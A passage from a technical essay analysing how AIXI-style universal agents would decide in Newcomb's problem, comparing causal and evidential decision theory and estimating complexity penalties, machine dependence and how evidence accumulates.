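An input-format agent with only fixed-content hypotheses splits its weight equally between a full box and an empty one, whichever action it feeds in. Its expected payoff is $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. Causal decision theory gives the same figures because it uses P(s), which is 0.5, whereas evidential decision theory uses P(s | a). Everitt and colleagues define the causal calculation by an intervention, an operation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that sets the action directly and deletes the factor P(a | s). A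 fixed-content program in the input format contains the factors that remain.

The input format can also produce the evidential figures. It does so if all the weight goes to programs that compute the content from the action, with 99 percent on programs that fill the box after one-boxing and 1 percent on programs that do the reverse.

| Format and hypotheses | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
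| Output format, conditioning on the action | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Input format, content fixed | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Input format, content computed from the action | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The first and third rows list the same dollar amounts, so an agent cannot tell from the money it finds whether a common cause or its own action explains the match.

### What counts as the hidden state

To delete P(a | s), a causal agent must know which part of its model is *s*. Everitt and colleagues show that the choice of *s* can change the agent's decision. They merge all of a model's hidden states into a single state with probability 1 and move the remaining uncertainty into the percepts. The probabilities of actions and percepts stay the same, and so do the choices of an evidential agent. But P(s) and P(s | a) are now both 1, so the causal agent agrees with the evidential one. With the 99 percent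 predictor, the causal agent's expected payoffs change from $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing to $990,000 and $11,000. Everitt and colleagues call it an open question how a modeller should decide what belongs in the hidden state.

A program that prints a history does not label any part of its computation as the hidden state, so a causal agent would need an extra rule for identifying causes from the code. Evidential decision theory only conditions on the action, which makes it easier to combine with a universal prior when the action is part of the program's output.

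Conditioning also has a drawback, which Everitt and colleagues illustrate with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents carry it. Carriers pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. An agent that conditions on its action puts its probability of infection at 0.8 if it pets the kitten and 0.2 if it refrains. It therefore values petting at −7 and refraining at −2, and leaves the kitten alone. A causal agent keeps the probability at 0.5 either way, values petting at −4 and refraining at −5, and pets the kitten. The formula has the same three factors as in Newcomb's problem, so an agent that conditions in one case also conditions in the other. Everitt and colleagues judge theories by how much utility the agent ends up with, and by that standard they favour both one-boxing and petting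 the kitten. They conclude that neither evidential nor causal decision theory is the final answer.

### Evidence from one action or from a whole policy

An agent that acts many times, as AIXI does, can condition in two ways. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent also counts everything it would do later. Causal decision theory has no such division, because interventions on later actions provide no evidence about the present.

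Everitt and colleagues separate the two rules with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Under the action-evidential rule, looking is not evidence about the content, so the plan of looking and then taking both boxes is worth $501,000. The same plan is worth $11,000 under the policy-evidential rule, because the intention to take both boxes is already evidence that the opaque box is empty. Agents following either rule decline to look, since they know they would take both boxes after seeing the content, and one-boxing without looking is worth $990,000.

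In another version, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs, because the contract makes one-boxing its better option and the predictor will foresee this. It values signing at $700,000 and refusing at $501,000. An evidential agent refuses because it expects to one-box anyway. AIXI's programs can represent the contract's effect, since later percepts may depend on earlier actions such as signing, but they cannot represent a predictor that responds to the agent's policy without any action in between.

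### Hoang's impossibility theorem and AIXI's escape

Lê Nguyên Hoang's *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* examines predictors of this kind. Hoang separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides, and assumes that the first is never certain what the second will do. He proves that there is a problem with *n* options in which every such agent must give a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to choosing badly, by its own estimate of the rewards.

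The proof uses *n* opaque boxes and a predictor that can compute the probability the agent assigns to picking each box. The predictor puts the reward in the first box whose probability is at most 1/*n*. Suppose there are two boxes and the agent expects to take the left one with probability 0.7. The reward then goes in the right box. The agent can work this out, yet it still expects that it will probably take the left box. If it had instead assigned the right box a probability above one half, the predictor would have put the reward in the left box.

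AIXI escapes the theorem because its framework rules out this predictor. The expected reward for an action must be the same however probable AIXI thought the action was:

```
expected reward given action X, when P(X) = p   =   expected reward given action X, when P(X) = q
```

Hoang does not count the escape as a strength. A real agent is part of its environment, and another part of that environment could examine the agent and exploit what it finds. If AIXI met a predictor that did this, AIXI would have to explain the results with programs that respond only to actions.

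*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* includes a milder predictor that also responds to the policy. The agent takes both boxes with probability *p*, and the predictor expects two-boxing with probability *q*, which depends on *p*. With the standard prizes, the expected payoff is $1,000 × *p* plus $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*). The best policy is always to one-box if *q* always rises by more than 0.001 times any increase in *p*, and always to two-box if *q* always rises by less. If neither condition holds, a mixture of the two can be best. An input-format program reads the action the agent has drawn, but never *p*.

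Hoang also analyses Newcomb's problem itself. His predictor has all of the agent's data and more, starts from the same prior, and arrives at a probability ω that the agent will one-box. It then tosses a coin with probability ω of heads and fills the box on heads. The agent doesn't know ω. Its own probability of one-boxing is *p*, and σ² is the variance of ω, which measures how far the agent expects the predictor's estimate to lie from *p*. Hoang derives:

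```
P(full | one-boxing)   =   p + σ²/p
P(full | two-boxing)   =   p − σ²/(1 − p)
difference             =   σ² / (p·(1 − p))
```

Conditioning favours one-boxing when this difference is at least the small prize divided by the large one, the same ratio as in the five-class calculation. If the agent considers itself equally likely to take one box or two, σ² must be at least 0.00025, a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. One-boxing is therefore the better choice when the predictor's estimate is equally likely to be 48 or 52 percent.

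If the predictor has no more data than the agent, σ² is zero and conditioning favors two-boxing, however large the prize. An output-format agent may therefore two-box against an accurate predictor if it can predict its own action equally well, because the prediction then adds no information. Hoang's derivation requires the predictor to have all of the agent's data, and he does not prove the result for cases where each has data the other lacks.

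### Universal agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter analyse the most direct output-format version of AIXI, which they call joint AIXI. It applies the universal prior to the whole history, both actions and percepts, and conditions on the action it is considering. This gives more weight to programs that predicted the action, and they identify the result as a form of action-evidential decision theory. Joint AIXI can represent a case where the predictor's forecast and the agent's action both follow from one earlier computable fact.

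Joint AIXI's hypotheses cannot include a predictor that runs joint AIXI's exact algorithm. The agent's actions are harder to compute than anything the programs in its hypotheses can produce, so the usual guarantee of convergence does not apply to its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter show how prediction can fail when the environment returns each action as the next percept. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole series of correct percepts falls towards zero, while the probability under AIXI's prior stays above a fixed positive number.

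Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one at each step repairs the failure for deterministic environments. Whether it also does so for random environments, such as one with a predictor that errs by chance 1 percent of the time, is an open question. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the harmful sequences itself.

Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture that converts every output-format hypothesis into an environment, then weights it only by how well it predicted percepts, which they think gives some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory. With the 99 percent predictor, if a single hypothesis contains the common cause, the box is full or empty with equal probability and the action usually matches. After conversion, a full box has probability 0.99 given one-boxing. If the common cause is instead split into two hypotheses of equal weight, one has a full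 box and a probable one-boxer, and the other has an empty box and a probable two-boxer. Considering an action no longer shifts weight between them, so a full box has probability 0.5 for either action, and two-boxing is better by $1,000.

Self-AIXI, proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead. Predicting itself does not by itself connect it to the predictor. As Wyeth and Hutter point out, Self-AIXI treats agent and environment as independent, so the prior weight of a policy and an environment together is the product of their separate weights:

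```
weight of policy π and environment ν   =   2^(−K(π)) · 2^(−K(ν))
```

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity. When such an agent considers one-boxing, it revises its beliefs about its policy but not about which environment it is in, so P(s | a) equals P(s). If the opaque box's content is fixed and equally likely to be $1,000,000 or nothing, one-boxing is again worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Like AIXI, the agent one-boxes only if it gives enough weight to environments that compute the content from the action.

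Reflective oracles address the problem that AIXI-like agents are too complex to appear in their own hypotheses. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probable output of programs that may themselves consult it, and it can answer at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, used one to build a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers.

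These environments can include a predictor that runs the agent's own algorithm. Whether the prediction varies with the action still depends on whether the action is an input to the program or part of its output. If it is an input, the predictor's copy of the algorithm gives the same answer for both actions the agent considers. Wyeth and Hutter regard switching between the two formats as trivial here, because programs with a reflective oracle can compute the probability of an action or a percept given what came before. They consider the approach underrated, partly because ordinary programs can approximate some reflective oracles by successive guesses.

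*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with the output format. Its hypotheses are universes, each containing the agent, its environment and any other agents. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and it conditions on what it does. The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Each copy cooperates because it takes its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. The same reasoning favours one-boxing against a predictor that runs the agent's algorithm.

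In this framework the simplicity prior favours a common cause. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior over universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment, because a universe with similar agents takes fewer bits to describe. Suppose the agent's algorithm and an unrelated algorithm for the predictor each take 1,000 bits, so that writing out both takes 2,000. If the predictor instead runs the agent's algorithm, the program can reuse that code with perhaps 20 extra bits, for a total of 1,020.

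The shared-code universe has far more weight than a universe with any one unrelated algorithm, but there can be up to 2^1000 unrelated algorithms of that length. Together they may have as much as 2^20 (about a million) times the weight of the shared-code universe. If their predictions are independent of the agent's choice, the shared-code universe raises the probability of a full box given one-boxing by only about a millionth, so the agent two-boxes. With the standard prizes, one-boxing is better before the agent has seen any predictions only if the second use of the code takes fewer than about ten bits.

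## Why dependence on the action is said to cost extra bits

With the standard prizes, a complexity penalty of 10 bits is enough to make AIXI two-box. The participant in the online debate who expected AIXI to two-box never calculated the penalty. This participant's argument, which can be called the penalty argument, was that a program in which the content depends on the action needs code that other programs don't need. The critics mostly disputed how much code that is.

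### The penalty argument

The argument begins with AIXI's experience. Before it meets the predictor, AIXI has watched a world in which unsupported objects fall and money stays where people put it. The shortest programs that reproduce a long record of such a world probably simulate something like physics, because a few general laws cover many observations.

Physics-like programs can also account for the predictor's success with other agents. In the defender's example, AIXI first watches the predictor play against 1,000 of them. The predictor either puts the money in the box or leaves it empty before each player comes in. AIXI keeps the box in view until the player opens it, and in at least 999 games the content matches the player's choice. A program that reproduces these games might simulate a predictor who examines each player and predicts that choice.

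In AIXI's own game, a causal-dependence program has to determine the box's content from the action it receives as input. The defender regarded this as a special case because the code would have to give the predictor, and nobody else in the simulated world, access to AIXI's action. It would also have to pick out the right action from all those AIXI ever takes.

The program must then hide that action from AIXI until AIXI has acted, because percepts in a chronological program cannot depend on later actions. In ordinary physics, events leave traces. A predictor who has just put a million dollars in a box might mention it or leave with a lighter bag. The defender thought it unlikely that information about AIXI's future action would reach the predictor without affecting anything AIXI could observe.

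Finally, the special case explains nothing in the history, because AIXI has not played yet and no past percept depends on the extra code. Removing that code shortens the program without changing the past percepts it prints. The defender concluded that almost all the weight goes to programs in which the box is already full or already empty, and that AIXI two-boxes.

This last step shows that the shorter program has more weight but not how much more, so the conclusion depends on how long the special case is.

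The defender added that the predictor could follow the same reasoning, foresee two-boxing and leave the box empty. Another participant suspected that this argument was circular but later accepted the proof. The suspicion had some basis, because a predictor can foresee two-boxing in this way only if the penalty is above the threshold. The forecast therefore cannot be used to show that the penalty is large. With a penalty of 5 bits, for example, a predictor who reasoned correctly about AIXI would foresee one-boxing and fill the box.

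### Code that the program already contains

AIXI's body is an exception to the simulated physics. Even in a fixed-content program, the action input determines whether the robot reaches for one box or two. One critic called the robot magical because something outside the simulation sets the voltages on its wires. A causal-dependence program can reuse the code that reads the action and only needs to send the action to a second place as well.

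In another forum discussion of AIXI, a participant explained what the first connection involves. To serve as an environment for AIXI, a short program that computes an entire universe needs extra code that finds the robot's output wires, overrides what physics would have done there, and copies the signals on the input wires into the percept. Someone replied that an AIXI that had studied its own hardware would favour programs in which physics alone produces the robot's behaviour. The first participant answered that such a program ignores the action it is fed, so it returns the same reward for every action and has no influence on AIXI's choice.

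This answer changes the threshold calculation. Suppose programs that ignore the action have 90 percent of the total weight. They add equally to both scores, so one-boxing is better when the causal-dependence programs have more than 0.001 of the remaining 10 percent, or 0.0001 of the total. Programs that consist of physics alone therefore do not support two-boxing. The programs that support two-boxing contain at least one break in physics, at the robot's wires.

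The defender can still point out that the connection to the arm reproduces what AIXI saw each of the many times it moved its arm, while the connection to the box has not reproduced anything yet. Reusing code reduces the number of extra bits needed for the connection to the box, but some are still needed.

It is also uncertain which program contains the special case. Suppose the shortest way to reproduce the 1,000 games is a general rule that the box is full if the player in front of it takes one box. When the player is AIXI's robot, the rule depends on what the robot does, which the action input determines. The rule then makes the content depend on AIXI's action without any added code, and a program would need extra code to exempt AIXI.

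What AIXI saw determines whether such a simple rule can reproduce the history. If AIXI didn't see inside the other players' boxes until they had chosen, the program can simulate each choice first and then fill the box. If AIXI saw the money go in, the program must output that percept before the player chooses, so it has to work out the choice from the player's simulated brain or code. It can't do this for AIXI, whose action comes from outside the simulation, so it needs a special case for AIXI. In the defender's version, AIXI does watch the predictor put the money in, which makes the need for a special case more plausible.

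### Leaving the content blank until the action arrives

One participant suggested that an environment program could treat the content of the box as a "thunk", a piece of code that a program stores and runs only when it needs the result. No percept or reward depends on the content until the robot opens the box, so the program can wait for the action, use it to compute the content, and then print the reward.

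A program that settles the box's content on Monday and simulates everyone's behaviour until Tuesday must keep traces of that content out of AIXI's percepts. Computing the content only when the box opens largely removes this problem, because there are no earlier traces to conceal. Another critic noted that the problem itself specifies an opaque box. The defender replied that ordinary physics accounts for the opacity, but not for a predictor with access to the action input. That reply is fair, but it concerns the bits needed to connect the action to the box and gives no reason to add more for concealment.

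The defender also objected that AIXI has strong evidence that the content was settled in advance, but AIXI's evidence consists of percepts. A program that prints the right percepts stays in AIXI's sum whether or not its simulated box had any content on Monday. The participant who proposed late evaluation conceded that AIXI would two-box if its hypotheses were restricted to explicit physical simulations with the actions patched into a control wire. AIXI's definition doesn't restrict them this way, although physics-like programs may still have most of the weight.

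To make the content depend on the action, a program with late evaluation still needs an instruction that computes the content from the action, and that instruction takes bits. Late evaluation alone is not enough, since a thunk that always returns "full" gives a full box for both actions.

### Halting, branching and solving for the percept

Under the definition of an environment in Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI does consider the programs described earlier, which run forever without output when the action contradicts the prediction. The defender doubted this, but the definition allows an environment to stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter mention that this could be interpreted as the end of the environment or the death of the agent.

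The defender's better objection was that such a program needs a check to compare the prediction with the action, and is shorter without it. Suppose the fixed-content programs have a combined weight of 1, split equally between full and empty, and each has a counterpart with a check that adds *c* bits. AIXI's scoring rule then gives:

```
one-boxing minus two-boxing  =  499,500 · 2^(−c)  −  1,000
```

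One-boxing is better if the check takes less than about 8.96 bits. If the empty-box programs instead have 99 times the weight of the full-box programs, the check must take less than about 3.2 bits. Halting programs therefore give weak support to one-boxing when AIXI expects an empty box.

A variant avoids this weakness by simulating two branches from the moment the predictor prepares the box, one with the box full and one with it empty, and discarding the branch that does not match the action. It returns a reward for either action, so AIXI scores it as an ordinary causal-dependence program. Expecting an empty box then makes no difference to the choice. The defender again objected that the branching takes extra code and explains nothing AIXI has observed.

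A constraint solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, without simulating events in order. The version proposed in the debate starts with axioms describing the physical world apart from AIXI, then adds AIXI's past actions as axioms about the control wires. It tries to prove that AIXI's input wire carries a 1 or a 0 at a given time, and prints whichever value it proves first. Its proposer thought that the program would be fairly simple and would let the decision control the content.

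The axioms determine whether the solver makes the box's content depend on AIXI's action. If they imply that the box is full regardless of the action, the solver proves that it is full for either action. If they also imply that the predictor is right, giving the solver the two-boxing action produces a contradiction. Every statement follows from contradictory axioms, so the output would depend on which proof the solver found first. To get causal dependence, the axioms must leave the content open and state that it matches the action.

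The defender objected that the extra axiom does not explain how the predictor walks, speaks and thinks, so the program needs other axioms for those. The defender also thought the axiom would require more bits if the predictor were right only 99 percent of the time. If 10 of 1,000 predictions were wrong, a program that assumes correct predictions would need about 78 bits to specify which 10. A physics-like program avoids those bits only if it can predict the errors. If it treats them as accidents, the errors add the same number of bits to both programs.

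### A different action and a different initial state

One critic rejected the charge of magic. In a deterministic world, if someone goes to the store today, the state of the universe at the big bang determined that trip. A world with the same laws in which the person stays at home must have started differently. A predictor who knew the initial state could foresee the trip without any influence running backwards in time.

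The critic treated AIXI's action input as part of the initial state. The inputs "one box" and "both" would then start two different worlds, and the predictor could be right in each. The defender replied that an action written into the beginning of the world might affect something AIXI observes before it acts. AIXI excludes every program where this happens, so the remaining programs still have to make the action available to the predictor but not to AIXI.

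A program could satisfy this condition by searching through possible initial states. When AIXI's action differs from what the simulated robot would have done, the program looks for an initial state that reproduces every percept printed so far and leads the robot to take AIXI's action. If the simulated predictor is accurate, it will usually have predicted that action, so the program needs no special rule about the predictor or the box. The search might take an enormous amount of time, but the universal prior doesn't penalize running time.

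Nobody in the debate wrote out such a program, so the length of its instructions is unknown. The new initial state could also differ from the old one in many ways that AIXI has not yet observed. The program might then predict the money correctly but predict much else incorrectly, unless further code made it search for a state close to the original.

### An illustrative ledger of bits

The critic who compared the action input to an initial state gave the estimate of less than a hundred bits, and thought AIXI could easily acquire a few hundred. A die throw supplies about 2.58 bits, a person's genome supplies thousands or millions, and a webcam might supply hundreds in a fraction of a second. The defender asked why AIXI would favour the longer hypothesis when simpler ones explain the world better.

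The defender's reply is correct for the observations the critic listed. A causal-dependence program and a fixed-content program need the same bits to reproduce a die throw, a genome or a webcam image, so those bits cancel when the two programs are compared.

Nobody broke the estimate of a hundred bits down into parts. The ledger below does so with numbers invented for illustration. It leaves out what both hypotheses share, such as the laws of physics, the robot's control wires and the treatment of other players.

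| Extra code (invented numbers) | Each fixed-content program | Dependence, compact code | Dependence, lengthy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that the box is full or empty | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Pointer to the right action | 0 bits | 2 bits | 12 bits |
| Recogniser for the predictor | 0 bits | 3 bits | 20 bits |
| Redirection of the action to the box | 0 bits | 4 bits | 10 bits |
| Total | 1 bit | 9 bits | 42 bits |

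Each fixed-content program uses one bit to specify "full" or "empty". Together the two programs weigh as much as one program without that bit, so the bit does not reduce the penalty for dependence on the action. The penalty is therefore 9 bits with the compact code and 42 bits with the lengthy code. With the compact code, AIXI one-boxes, but it would two-box if the recogniser took 4 bits instead of 3.

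The length of the pointer depends on how the program identifies the action. Picking out one cycle by number from a million takes about 20 bits, while an instruction to use the current action might take only a few. The defender pointed out that a program for several games, perhaps in cycles 5, 67, 166, 190 and 222, would need a routine that recognises a Newcomb problem and uses the current action. That routine would make the cycle numbers unnecessary, so an estimate that includes both in full counts some bits twice.

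The recogniser's length depends on how the program represents the world. A program that tracks individual particles has no label for the predictor or the box, so it must describe where to find them. It may be able to shorten this description by starting from the robot's position, which it must specify anyway. A program that represents people and boxes as whole objects may already contain suitable labels.

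Several different programs can also add to the probability of dependence. If eight designs each need 12 extra bits, their combined weight is 8 × 2^(−12), or 2^(−9), the same as one design that needs 9 extra bits. An estimate based on a single program can therefore overstate the penalty. Fixed-content programs also come in many designs, and variations equally available to both hypotheses cancel in the comparison.

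### Whether the penalty grows with experience

The defender claimed that the complexity penalty rises as AIXI gathers information, making AIXI increasingly resemble a causal decision theorist. But the penalty cannot rise for any particular pair of programs that both reproduce the history, because their lengths never change.

The penalty for causal dependence can grow or shrink as observations eliminate programs. Suppose that early on, the fixed-content programs together weigh as much as one program of 100 bits, and the causal-dependence programs as much as one of 105 bits, so the penalty is 5 bits. Further observations then eliminate all of these programs, leaving only longer ones. If the remaining fixed-content and causal-dependence programs weigh as much as single programs of 5,000 and 5,030 bits, respectively, the penalty has grown to 30 bits. If the figures are 5,000 and 5,003, it has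 shrunk to 3 bits.

There is some reason to expect the penalty to grow. A crude program for a short history may be little more than a table of actions and rewards, where linking the action to the money takes very little code. In a detailed physical simulation, the same link needs extra code to locate the box. But the simulation also contains more code that the link can reuse, such as its descriptions of the robot and the predictor. Neither side in the debate showed which effect is larger. The claim that the penalty grows is therefore a conjecture about the programs that still fit the history, and it does not follow from the prior.

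### Program length depends on the machine

All these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. In a language that uses 8 bits for each character, AIXI would one-box if the special case were one character long and two-box if it were two. Some languages delay every computation until the program needs the result, so late evaluation takes no extra code. A language built for logical deduction would shorten the constraint solver.

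A compiler is a program that lets one universal machine run another's programs. Suppose machine B needs a compiler of *c* bits to run A's programs, and A needs one of *d* bits to run B's. The shortest program for a hypothesis is then at most *c* bits longer on B than on A, and at most *d* bits shorter. The complexity penalty compares two such lengths, so the possible changes add up:

```
penalty on A − (c + d)   ≤   penalty on B   ≤   penalty on A + (c + d)
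```

If both compilers take 50 bits, a penalty of 9 bits on A could be anything from −91 to 109 bits on B. At −91 bits, AIXI would be almost certain that its action determines the content.

This difference matters less when the task is to predict a long sequence. Leike and Hutter point out that a change of machine can add only a limited number of errors, and in a long enough sequence these are a negligible share of the predictions. In Newcomb's problem the agent may choose only once, and a limit on the total number of errors does not show whether that choice is one of them.

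Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, distinguishes two readings of "up to a constant". For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero as sequences get longer. But if the sequence is fixed first, its complexity on two machines can differ by any amount, depending on which machines are chosen. Newcomb's problem resembles the second case because the hypotheses are fixed before the machine is chosen, so a suitable machine can make the penalty arbitrarily large or small.

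Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the universal prior learns so well. In his account, the prior learns computable patterns because it dominates every rival hypothesis, meaning that it gives each at least some fixed share of weight. Every universal machine yields a prior with this property. A machine on which the penalty is 9 bits and one on which it is 11 are equally good by this standard, although AIXI one-boxes with the first and two-boxes with the second. The same family of priors can also be defined with random sources other than fair coin flips, and then weight is no longer directly linked to program length.

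Sterkenburg reports S. Neth's 2023 objection to a possible defence of the universal prior, that its different versions will come to agree as data accumulate. Nobody can compute the universal prior, so anyone who wants to use it needs a computable approximation, and two such approximations need not converge on the same predictions. A defender therefore cannot rely on approximation to solve the problem of uncomputability and also on eventual agreement to solve the problem of differences between versions.

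In the other forum discussion of AIXI, one participant accepted that the choice of programming language is arbitrary but did not see this as a problem, because every practical agent requires some arbitrary choices. This may satisfy someone building an agent, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether simplicity favours one-boxing, since the choice of language can determine the answer before any argument about the predictor begins.

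### Priors that stop AIXI from exploring

A general theorem limits how much the choice of universal machine can affect the complexity of a string, but Leike and Hutter show that no such theorem holds for AIXI's behaviour. They construct universal machines on which AIXI behaves very badly, and two of these constructions apply directly to Newcomb's problem.

The first, which Leike and Hutter call the indifference prior, is for an agent with a finite lifetime of *m* cycles. With two actions available, the machine treats the first *m* bits of every program as a mask. A 1 swaps the two actions for that cycle, and a 0 leaves them unchanged. For every program that receives "one box" when AIXI takes one box, there is an equally long program that receives "both". If AIXI's lifetime consists of a single choice, the score of each action is the average of the two scores on the original machine. The actions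 therefore tie regardless of the complexity penalty on the original machine, and AIXI's choice depends on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than *m* bits and its design depends on the agent's lifetime.

The second construction, the dogmatic prior, starts with any computable policy, such as always taking both boxes. It adds an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, this environment gives a reward of zero forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a small positive number ε, the new mixture is:

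```
new mixture  =  1/2 · (punishing environment)  +  ε/2 · (ordinary mixture)
```

While AIXI follows the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture give every percept the same probability, so no observation can shift weight between them. The punishing environment keeps 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight. Deviating from the policy has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), because only the ordinary mixture can reward it. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

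If the largest payoff in Newcomb's problem, $1,001,000, counts as a reward of 1 and ε is 0.0001, departing from the policy is worth at most about $100. If the policy is to two-box, AIXI expects at least $1,000 from following it, so it takes both boxes. If the policy is to one-box, AIXI takes one box whenever it expects more than about $100 from doing so. The programs' lengths on the original machine no longer determine AIXI's choice.

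A compiler that runs the original machine's programs on a machine with a dogmatic prior can be short. By Leike and Hutter's formula, it takes at most −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, which is 10 bits when ε is 0.001. The compiler in the other direction can be much longer, because it has to describe the policy, ε and the original machine.

A dogmatic prior also keeps AIXI from finding out that it is wrong. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI receives a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. It sticks to a policy that gets only every third bit right, even though random guessing would do better. More generally, AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes but may never learn the value of those it avoids. An AIXI that always two-boxes may therefore never learn what one-boxing would have paid.

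These machines are contrived, and one could try to exclude them by defining a natural universal machine. Leike and Hutter discuss an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable probability distribution over machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Accepting only machines that have short compilers to and from a reference machine still requires someone to choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, which depends on the machine.

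A defender of the penalty argument could reply that ordinary programming languages are not contrived, and that a special case in any of them would take more than two characters. This is plausible, and it would put the penalty above 10 bits for AIXIs built on such languages. But the reply relies on conventions that programmers chose for other purposes.

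## Which evidence can overcome the penalty

At a penalty of 100 bits, the upper end of the critic's estimate, AIXI needs just over 90 bits of evidence for causal dependence before it one-boxes. A correct prediction is evidence only against programs that gave it a lower probability. Some fixed-content programs predict every match with certainty, so even a long run of correct predictions is no evidence against them.

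### What one game can reveal

Suppose AIXI takes both boxes and finds $1,000. The opaque box was empty, so AIXI discards every program in which it was full. The programs in which the box is empty whichever action AIXI takes remain, and so do the causal-dependence programs, because both return $1,000 for two-boxing. These two kinds of program differ only in the payoff for one-boxing, which AIXI did not observe. Similarly, if AIXI had one-boxed and found $1,000,000, it could not tell what two-boxing would have paid.

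A single game doesn't show what the other action would have produced, but it still provides some evidence because it rules out some of the fixed-content programs. Suppose the full-box and empty-box programs have equal weight. Either one-boxing and finding the million or two-boxing and finding nothing then removes half of their total weight, which is one bit in favour of dependence. If the empty-box programs have 99 percent of the total, two-boxing and finding nothing gives only 0.014 bits, while one-boxing and finding the million gives 6.6 bits.

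AIXI may find the million after one-boxing in game 7 and nothing after two-boxing in game 8. A program in which the box was full in game 7 and empty in game 8 regardless of AIXI's choices still fits these results, and no later game can refute it. It becomes less probable than a causal-dependence program only because it must specify the box's content separately for each game, while the causal-dependence program covers all the games with one rule.

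### Matches that could be due to chance

The weakest rival hypothesis is that the box's contents are set in each game without regard to the choices, as if by a coin toss. In AIXI's sum, this hypothesis is represented by many programs, each with its own list of contents, which adds one bit per game to the program's length. A causal-dependence program needs no such list. As a critic pointed out, it computes the contents from AIXI's choices, which are input and so add nothing to the program's length.

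Each match therefore adds one bit to the log odds for dependence. Starting from a penalty of 100 bits, the log odds after *n* matches are:

```
log odds for dependence  =  −100 + n
```

One-boxing has the higher expected value once the log odds exceed −9.96 bits, which is equivalent to the decision threshold of 0.001. AIXI crosses this threshold at the 91st match, and the odds are even at the 100th.

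Evidence accumulates more slowly when the predictor sometimes errs. Suppose the prediction is right with probability 0.99 under the dependence hypothesis. A match adds log₂(0.99/0.5), or 0.986 bits, and a mismatch subtracts 5.64 bits. If the predictor really is that accurate, the average gain is 0.99 × 0.986 − 0.01 × 5.64, or about 0.92 bits per game, and it takes about 109 games to reach even odds. The other rows below use the same calculation.

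| Predictor's accuracy | Average gain per game | Games to the decision threshold | Games to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 91 | 100 |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | about 98 | about 109 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | about 170 | about 188 |
| 60% | 0.029 bits | about 3,180 | about 3,440 |

An evidential decision theorist who knew that the predictor was right 60 percent of the time, whichever action she took, would one-box in the first game, but AIXI would need thousands of games to overcome the penalty.

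These figures assume that AIXI sees the content after every game and that the same mechanism operates each time, so the 100-bit penalty applies only once. They also assume that AIXI takes each action about equally often and in no pattern. They are calculated as though each choice were the last, which ignores the value of exploring. AIXI plans ahead and might one-box early because the result would help it in later games, although under some priors it never explores.

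### A rival that forecasts the choice

A stronger rival to the causal-dependence hypothesis is a program containing a predictor who works out AIXI's choice from facts settled before the game, then fills the box or leaves it empty. AIXI treats this as a fixed-content program, which favours two-boxing. If the predictor's forecasts are right, the program also reproduces every match between AIXI's choice and the box's contents, so each match adds zero bits of evidence for causal dependence over this rival.

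A routine that forecasts the boxes' contents makes a fixed-content program longer. If causal dependence adds 100 bits to a base program and the routine adds 60, then for the first 60 games listing the contents takes fewer bits than forecasting them, and each match between choice and contents reduces the dependence program's disadvantage by one bit. After that, forecasting takes fewer bits than listing, and the dependence program remains 40 bits longer than the forecasting program however many games follow. If the routine adds 160 bits instead, the dependence program is as short as the listing program after about 100 games and ends up 60 bits shorter than the forecasting program.

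The matches can therefore supply at most about as many bits as it takes to describe AIXI's choices, given everything else in the program. If no short routine reproduces the choices, the rival has to store them and loses up to one bit per game.

The defender of the penalty argument thought the routine would be short because the predictor would only have to reason about AIXI's choice rule, much as the people in the debate were doing, rather than run it. No program can forecast all of AIXI's actions, since AIXI is uncomputable, but a rival hypothesis only needs to be right about the games played so far.

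Another participant described a predictor that reads the agent's source code, simulates it for a long but limited time, and fills the box only if the simulated agent definitely one-boxes. To simulate AIXI, this predictor would have to simulate AIXI's own model of the predictor, and so on without end, so time runs out and the predictor leaves the box empty. AIXI can foresee this, so it two-boxes. The defender then proposed a cleverer predictor that proves theorems about AIXI instead of simulating it, and expected the same outcome. In both cases the box's content follows from facts available before AIXI acts, and repeated games would give AIXI no reason to revise its opinion.

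For AIXI, evidence that the predictor is well informed supports a fixed-content program. Hoang found in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* that such evidence has the opposite effect on agents that condition on their own actions.

### An agent that always two-boxes

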